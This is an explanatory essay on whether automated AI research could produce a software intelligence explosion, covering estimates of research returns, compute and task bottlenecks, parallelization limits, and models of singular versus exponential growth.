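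Only some kinds of software improvement clearly add labour. If A measures how efficiently a company can run an AI system, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. If A instead measures how efficiently the company can train a system, the same chips yield a more capable researcher but no additional ones. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the two kinds of improvement separate returns, and in its model both must exceed 1.

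### How a tenfold acceleration could take 17 months

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the model, which makes r about 1.39 and the growth rate proportional to A^0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone needs to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Growth is ten times as fast as at the start once A^0.39 has risen tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

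4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

When growth is ten times as fast, five weeks produce as much progress as a year at today's pace. More than half of the 17 months pass before the pace doubles. If the same numbers held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite about two months after the ninth doubling, so the model must fail near the bottom of the table or soon after.

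The example assumes that automated research starts at today's pace, which may be too cautious. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. Forethought guesses that extra labour on this scale might shorten the first doubling to a month or two.

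However, the first AI systems to match expert researchers could need much more computing power to run. Forethought notes that if they had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

A bigger problem is that λ is 1.40. Taken at face value, this means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although λ is supposed to represent the waste from duplicated work. The figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI. They call such values unrealistic and explain that their data cannot separate λ from β, though they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

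But the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r, so the same r can produce different timetables. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which is still fast.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the work of human researchers. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of output by that of input, as in the calculation for the American economy. It works well when both have grown exponentially for a long time.

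Erdil and colleagues show how large the simple method's error can be in other cases. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes, and output by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. Output grew by 55% a year and input by 23%, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the model to the whole series of about 255 data points, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple method's estimate was too high by a factor of about three, which put r on the other side of the threshold.

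Most fields have much poorer records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress, along with yearly counts of the people who published on the subject. They started from a very broad range of possible values, with a 90% chance that r lay between 0.03 and 37.5, and narrowed it using the one data point. (SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources.)

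| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

People who accept these figures still disagree about which to trust. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, gives most weight to chess because its data are the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. Forethought gives more weight to computer vision because it is closer to research on the most advanced AI. Both reasons are good, but the chess data come from a program that plays a board game, which makes them less relevant, and computer vision supplies only one data point.

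Forethought also adjusts the figures by judgement, with no measurements to support any of the adjustments. It raises them by a factor of up to two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model or letting it think faster. It suggests another factor of two for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss. Its best guess is then 1 to 4. Forethought cuts this range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments, and automated researchers in this scenario would not. The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold.

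Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues, who averaged these results for the 17-month example, report a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they are compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

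Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on publications, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that each year the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research input and staff one-third. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

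### Why the estimates may mislead

Publications are a rough measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill describe counting papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the same data as counts of authors, but either count depends on how one defines the field. For example, the residual connections in today's language models owe much to work on computer vision, which a count of language researchers leaves out. A wider count would include many people whose work never helped language models.

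Leaving some researchers out skews the estimate only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. If academic research grew more slowly than research at OpenAI, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, an estimate based on OpenAI alone overstates the growth in research effort and makes r too low.

In the American productivity data, Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject the possibility that λ is 0, which would mean that the measured number of researchers had no effect on progress and the two had simply risen together. The chess data do show an effect. For a field with only one data point, the estimate of r assumes that Jones's equation describes the field correctly, and there is no way to check.

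Forethought defends the equation by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea improves software by some percentage. It also cites industries such as solar panels, where costs have fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But it concedes that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn its whole analysis. Economists have tested the equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year, so it may hold for ordinary growth but not for an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research labour many times over in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel.

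Another serious problem is that AI companies and universities obtained far more computing power over the period the estimates cover, and used it to run more and larger experiments. If the extra compute produced some of the improvement in software, crediting all of that improvement to researchers makes r too high. Some of the best ideas also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they train with little. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at scale also take the most compute to discover and test. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of easy improvements sooner than the historical record suggests.

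The available estimates for AI also mostly concern the efficiency of training. The model needs estimates for running a finished system, because the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply a company can do that. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are in the two cases.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out the improvements developers make after an AI model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which, within particular domains, a single such improvement often helped as much as five times the training compute. Measuring research effort by the number of researchers may also undervalue ability. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would add more to research than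 the model accounts for.

### Correcting for compute, and the experiments that might help

Ho and Whitfill's own correction for compute is large enough to reverse their result. Suppose that research input is a combination of experimental compute K and labour L:

research input = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which research input rises when compute (K) rises by 1%. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the condition for an explosion becomes (1 − ε) · r > 1.

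Ho and Whitfill estimate ε from the share of a company's research budget that goes to compute, which is a fair guide if markets are competitive. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. A more careful calculation that includes stock compensation and counts only research staff gives about 75%. They settle on two-thirds, which divides every estimate of r by three and lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. An explosion would then require an uncorrected r above 3, and of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models includes values that high.

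This correction is as uncertain as the figures it corrects. It relies on one company's spending in one year, and the share could change once AI labour became abundant. It also assumes that about 2% more labour can always offset a 1% shortfall in compute, however scarce compute becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the data support either easy substitution between labour and compute or hardly any, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Still, a plausible change in one assumption moves all three of Ho and Whitfill's publication-based central estimates from above the threshold to below it. The published values of r therefore make a software intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but they give no good reason to think it more likely than not.

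Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data would settle much, and they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much each group improved the software. If researchers with little compute did nearly as well as those with a lot, compute would be less of an obstacle than the correction suggests. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute.

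Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Existing studies compare published systems that differ in both, but an experiment could change one and hold the other fixed. If most of the progress came from data, they might become more doubtful about an explosion, though they add that AI systems could produce and filter data themselves.

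Testing whether an idea works at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations outside the AI companies could afford. The companies also hold figures that would improve the estimates without any experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among human staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

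## What could hold the feedback loop back?

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if a growing number of automated researchers can keep turning their work into progress. They would need chips to run experiments and data to train new systems. They might have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI cannot do, or they might become too numerous to work together usefully. Any of these bottlenecks could slow or stop the loop, even if ideas got harder to find only gradually.

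### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If the number of researchers grew but the number of chips didn't, each researcher would have less compute. They might make up for this by thinking longer about which experiments to run. Otherwise, they would come up with good ideas faster than they could test them.

Economists describe the two possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divided r by three, assumed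 σ was exactly 1.

The usual formula for combining experimental compute K and labour L is:

research input = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If γ is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, and compute stays fixed, then extra labour multiplies research input as follows:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
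|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times | none |
| 2.58 | 20 times | 1,700 times | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research input reaches a limit, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. A σ of 0.8 would still allow a temporary spurt, with research input rising to up to five times its present level.

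To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies increased their compute per employee by even more. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

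Their second calculation allows for the possibility that an idea has to work in models of nearly the largest size before a company can rely on it. It replaces raw compute with the number of experiments at that size a company can afford. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

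The two calculations disagree because raw compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. The largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That implies they were using compute to replace other things if the relevant price is that of raw compute, but that they had trouble doing without it if the relevant price is that of a large experiment.

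Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the first estimate, but it reduced that estimate to about zero. The second estimate depends on poorer data. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant throughout their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed.

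The reported ratio may also be wrong for 2024 itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would not affect either estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The results hardly changed when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as similar to their main result, although it is on the other side of the threshold.

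The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. A company could therefore run no more experiments at the largest size than before.

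Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and his co-authors that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, new algorithms would help only companies with enough training compute to use them, and progress with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop. But developers may have concentrated on algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They might have looked for different algorithms if they had expected their stock of chips to stay fixed.

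### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even with enough compute, research might stall on the tasks that still need people. Jones's equation cannot represent this because it treats all research labour as interchangeable. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides AI research into many tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for neglecting another. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly.

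Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and becomes vastly more efficient at them, but the other 10% still need people. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, research would go at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example, even if all the human researchers moved to the remaining tasks. If tasks can substitute for each other to the degree Tadepalli thinks most plausible, the limit is about 370 times. In either case, research can't speed up past the limit until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

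Now suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but doesn't become more efficient. The company's chips can do only as much work as before, spread over more tasks. The automated workforce has stopped growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI, and capability returns are r applied to the limit placed on research by tasks that only humans can do. An explosion requires both to be above 1.

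To estimate efficiency gains, he takes a weighted average of four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling. Half the weight goes to the only estimate that concerns running finished models. This gives a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency rose only slightly faster than research effort.

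Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli relies on the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He infers from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

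Because all these figures are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns were above 1, producing an explosion, in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

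The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth that produced one. The four published estimates of this rate range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, so it probably understates what a company with a large but fixed stock of chips could achieve.

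The evidence for the high estimate of capability returns is limited. Tadepalli inferred the distribution of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he had included all tasks longer than one hour, his central estimate would have fallen from 3.45 to about 1.4. The longest task in his sample took 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

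Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, although he calls the compute for them "one of the biggest potential bottlenecks". When he counts growth in experimental compute as part of the growth in research effort, efficiency returns fall to 0.8 under his central estimate of efficiency progress. This omission probably makes an explosion look too likely in his main result.

Two other omissions have the opposite effect. If an AI became better than any human at choosing which research to pursue, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency, although better choices might speed up all the other work. The model also assumes that people will always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over all of them.

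Partial automation can also produce an acceleration that soon fades. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check the results, such as in making finished models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of model. Once the easy parts take almost no effort, further gains must come from the parts where AI helps less. Some kinds of improvement also run out quickly. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of the physically possible speed, perfecting it can only double its speed.

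### Chips and the wider economy

A real company would not be limited to a fixed stock of chips. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and AI could help increase it by designing better chips and earning the money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these wider feedback loops. In the model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and a larger economy pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

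Explosive growth may require surprisingly little automation. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. Chip research has a particularly large effect because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

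The 13% figure comes from a version of the model in which more output from automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of human work, which removes one of the main obstacles to the feedback loop. Without that assumption, each additional AI worker would contribute less than the last, and growth would slow again. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in practice. They show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

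Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to a fast takeoff. If the loops are only just strong enough, output might take many decades to become infinite in the model. In a simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years, but the simulation leaves out the bottlenecks from human tasks. The wider loops could keep an explosion going when a chip shortage would otherwise stop it, but only as fast as people or robots could build chip factories and power stations.

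Compute growth could also slow for reasons unrelated to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues mention limits on electricity and capital, as well as political opposition. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Too many researchers at once

A company that could automate every research task and buy all the chips it wanted might still be unable to use a billion AI researchers at once. Jones's equation has no such limit. Even if λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

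Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and most of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

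Better tools would let more people work at once. With an accurate simulation of the production line, for example, the engineers could test many changes at the same time. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. At any moment, either the number of researchers or this technology limits research.

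What happens after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research effort, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than AI technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

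An r below 1 still rules out a software intelligence explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AI research is limited partly by how long experiments take. Each training run includes calculations that have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment finish sooner. Research is also limited by coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from each other's results.

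AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies of a system can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, although developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team.

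Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than difficulty in using them, and he still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. His argument therefore casts more doubt on predictions of when an explosion would happen than on the claim that one could happen. It also applies mainly to the number of researchers, so more intelligent AI systems could speed up progress without hitting the same limit.

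### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by people. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Developers can already partly work around a shortage of data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts, check which ones succeed and learn from the results. AI research suits this method because an AI agent can often change software and quickly measure whether it improved. In biology, feedback may depend on slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to limit which subjects AI masters than to stop it from improving at AI research, which could produce an explosion in a narrow set of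 skills.

### The bottleneck that matters most

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Still, compute for experiments looks like the most serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. If labour cannot replace compute, adding AI researchers soon stops helping, however high r is. Better AI can directly reduce the number of tasks that need people, and it can help with coordination and data, but a shortage of experimental compute would continue until a company obtained more chips or found ways to learn more from small experiments.

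Tadepalli would prioritize measuring efficiency progress. A better figure would be valuable, but it could not show how much progress would continue without new chips, because past gains came while companies were rapidly adding compute. An experiment could test this more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams different amounts of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers to reduce the cost. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

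A test of the compute bottleneck would give groups with different numbers of AI agents the same total compute for experiments. If larger groups kept making more progress, thinking would be replacing experiments. If progress levelled off after the first few agents, either a shortage of compute or poor coordination could be responsible. Repeating the test with compute that grew in proportion to the number of agents would help to distinguish the two. Researchers would then have to try the successful ideas in some of the largest models, because discoveries that worked only in small models wouldn't remove the bottleneck.

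## How fast and how far could progress go before it levelled off?

People use the word "explosion" for three patterns of growth. In the mildest, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. Chan and colleagues' definition counts this as an intelligence explosion if the new pace is fast enough. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so AI might improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. In singular growth, AI would pass every finite level before a particular date.

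Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Jones's equation makes it easy to confuse this with faster-than-exponential growth, because growth in the equation is always singular when fully automated research has an r above 1. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation. If AI's monthly growth rate rose by ten percentage points every month forever, growth would be faster than exponential, but AI's level would still be finite on every date.

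The difference matters even though nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. With singular growth, more and more progress happens in the last days before the date when growth would become infinite, so assuming it leads people to expect a very sudden takeoff.

### The time each cycle takes

Ord illustrates singular growth with a case based on a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work needed for the next doubling. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, the next a quarter of a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

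Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slower version in which the cost of computing initially halved every four years and people spent a fixed amount each year on AI researchers. If the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, as much AI as the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that budget, it took about 21 and a half years. Solomonoff regarded such infinities as a sign that the equations had stopped working, but he still thought it very likely that the scientific workforce could grow at least a hundredfold before that happened.

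These cases produce a singularity because each cycle of the feedback loop takes less time than the one before. Ord calls the duration of a cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose instead that every trip takes three months, perhaps because a company needs that long to train a new system. Only 16 trips then fit into four years. If ability starts at 10 on some scale and each trip squares it, after four years it will be 1 followed by 65,536 zeros, which is still finite. Only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a fixed generation time rules out a singularity however large the gains are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but can never fall below some minimum.

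Even if the generation time falls towards zero, it may not fall quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the hundredth ends after about five years and the millionth after about 14. The total time keeps growing without limit as generations are added.

Ord's theorem combines these points. Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip takes, and let ΔAₙ be the gain in ability it brings. Growth is singular if and only if:

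ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time and their gains add up to more than any finite amount. The gains can shrink from one trip to the next and still add up to that much. If ability rises by 1 on the first trip, ½ on the second, ⅓ on the third and so on, it eventually passes every level. With Solomonoff's shrinking delays, it would reach infinity within four years.

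Ord concludes that we should normally expect a strong feedback loop to produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, although this is a rare special case in the usual equations. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for the equation that Chan and colleagues use. They assume that better software adds to the automated workforce only after a fixed deployment delay, and find that any delay, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time.

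But growth remains extremely fast. In Li and colleagues' main example, which uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, software quality becomes infinite after about 17 months if the company can use each improvement immediately. (This is about two months sooner than in Chan and colleagues' own example, because the first doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5.) With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved about a millionfold six months later and a trillionfold six months after that.

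Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random, and find that the uncertainty in timing depends heavily on how large each one is. In their model without a delay, 90% of the possible dates for the singularity fall within about two and a half months of each other if each new idea improves software by 1%, and within 22 months if each idea doubles software quality.

### From human speed to machine speed

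Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the prompts and tools around a model in seconds, but this will soon stop helping if the model itself doesn't change. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. AI could shorten many of these delays considerably, but each probably has some minimum.

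If each trip around the loop improves AI by a roughly constant percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at about the present pace.
2. Automation shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Improvements run out, and ability levels off.

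Suppose each trip improves AI by 10%. If a trip takes six months, AI improves by 21% a year. If automation gradually shortens the trip to one week but can shorten it no further, AI eventually improves about 140-fold a year. The acceleration stops there, but progress is still far too fast for human institutions to follow.

Progress could level off well before it reaches the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips may be much less efficient than the best possible computers, and neural networks may be much less capable than the best possible programs. A shortage of training data could also cap progress, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that it would only slow progress down. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Two intelligence explosions might therefore plateau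 at quite different levels of capability.

Early measurements cannot show which kind of growth is under way, because whether growth is singular depends on every later cycle of the loop. Growth could surge after a slow stretch or fade after a rapid one. Still, Ord counts a high return on research as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, which would show how fast the loop is running and whether it is still speeding up.

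### When only the measure goes to infinity

A graph of progress can show a singularity even when nothing infinite has happened. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right completes about 100 tasks for each failure, and one that gets 99.9% right completes about 1,000. If a graph plots tasks completed per failure, a system that never fails has an infinite score. A graph of the percentage of tasks it gets right would show the same progress ending at 100%.

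Ord compares this to the history of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to show that this singularity was an artefact of the coordinates.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, has the same weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR tests. The system might still be unable to learn continually from experience or think creatively, and another system might do the same tasks with much less compute.

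Whether progress looks like a singularity can also depend on how it is measured. If the efficiency of AI software went to infinity, AI might solve every problem whose answers a computer can check, but remain mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score automatically. A broad measure of ability that included both kinds of work might show a finite improvement.

Plotting the same measure on a logarithmic scale cannot hide a singularity in this way, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But, as with chess ratings, the scale can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary, so it is safer to measure how long AI takes to make a specific advance.

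### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to estimate how much a software intelligence explosion would compress progress. Its scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the research for safety checks or legal review. The outcome depends on four uncertain quantities:

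| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) with fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A computer draws a random value for each quantity, calculates how long each successive doubling of software would take, and repeats this many times. In each run, r falls by a constant amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress starts to slow when r falls below 1, which can happen long before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling.

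| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

"Years of progress" here means overall AI progress, from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of it, so fitting three years of overall progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either the limits to be implausibly far off or a completely new approach to AI.

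The 57% figure depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress became six times as fast and never accelerated again, a year would still bring three years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it is at least that large, close to the full simulation's 57%. Over a year, the simulations that accelerate seem to roughly offset those that slow down.

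The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. The initial speed-up alone would give about a 21% chance of fitting three years of progress into four months, but the simulations give 41%.

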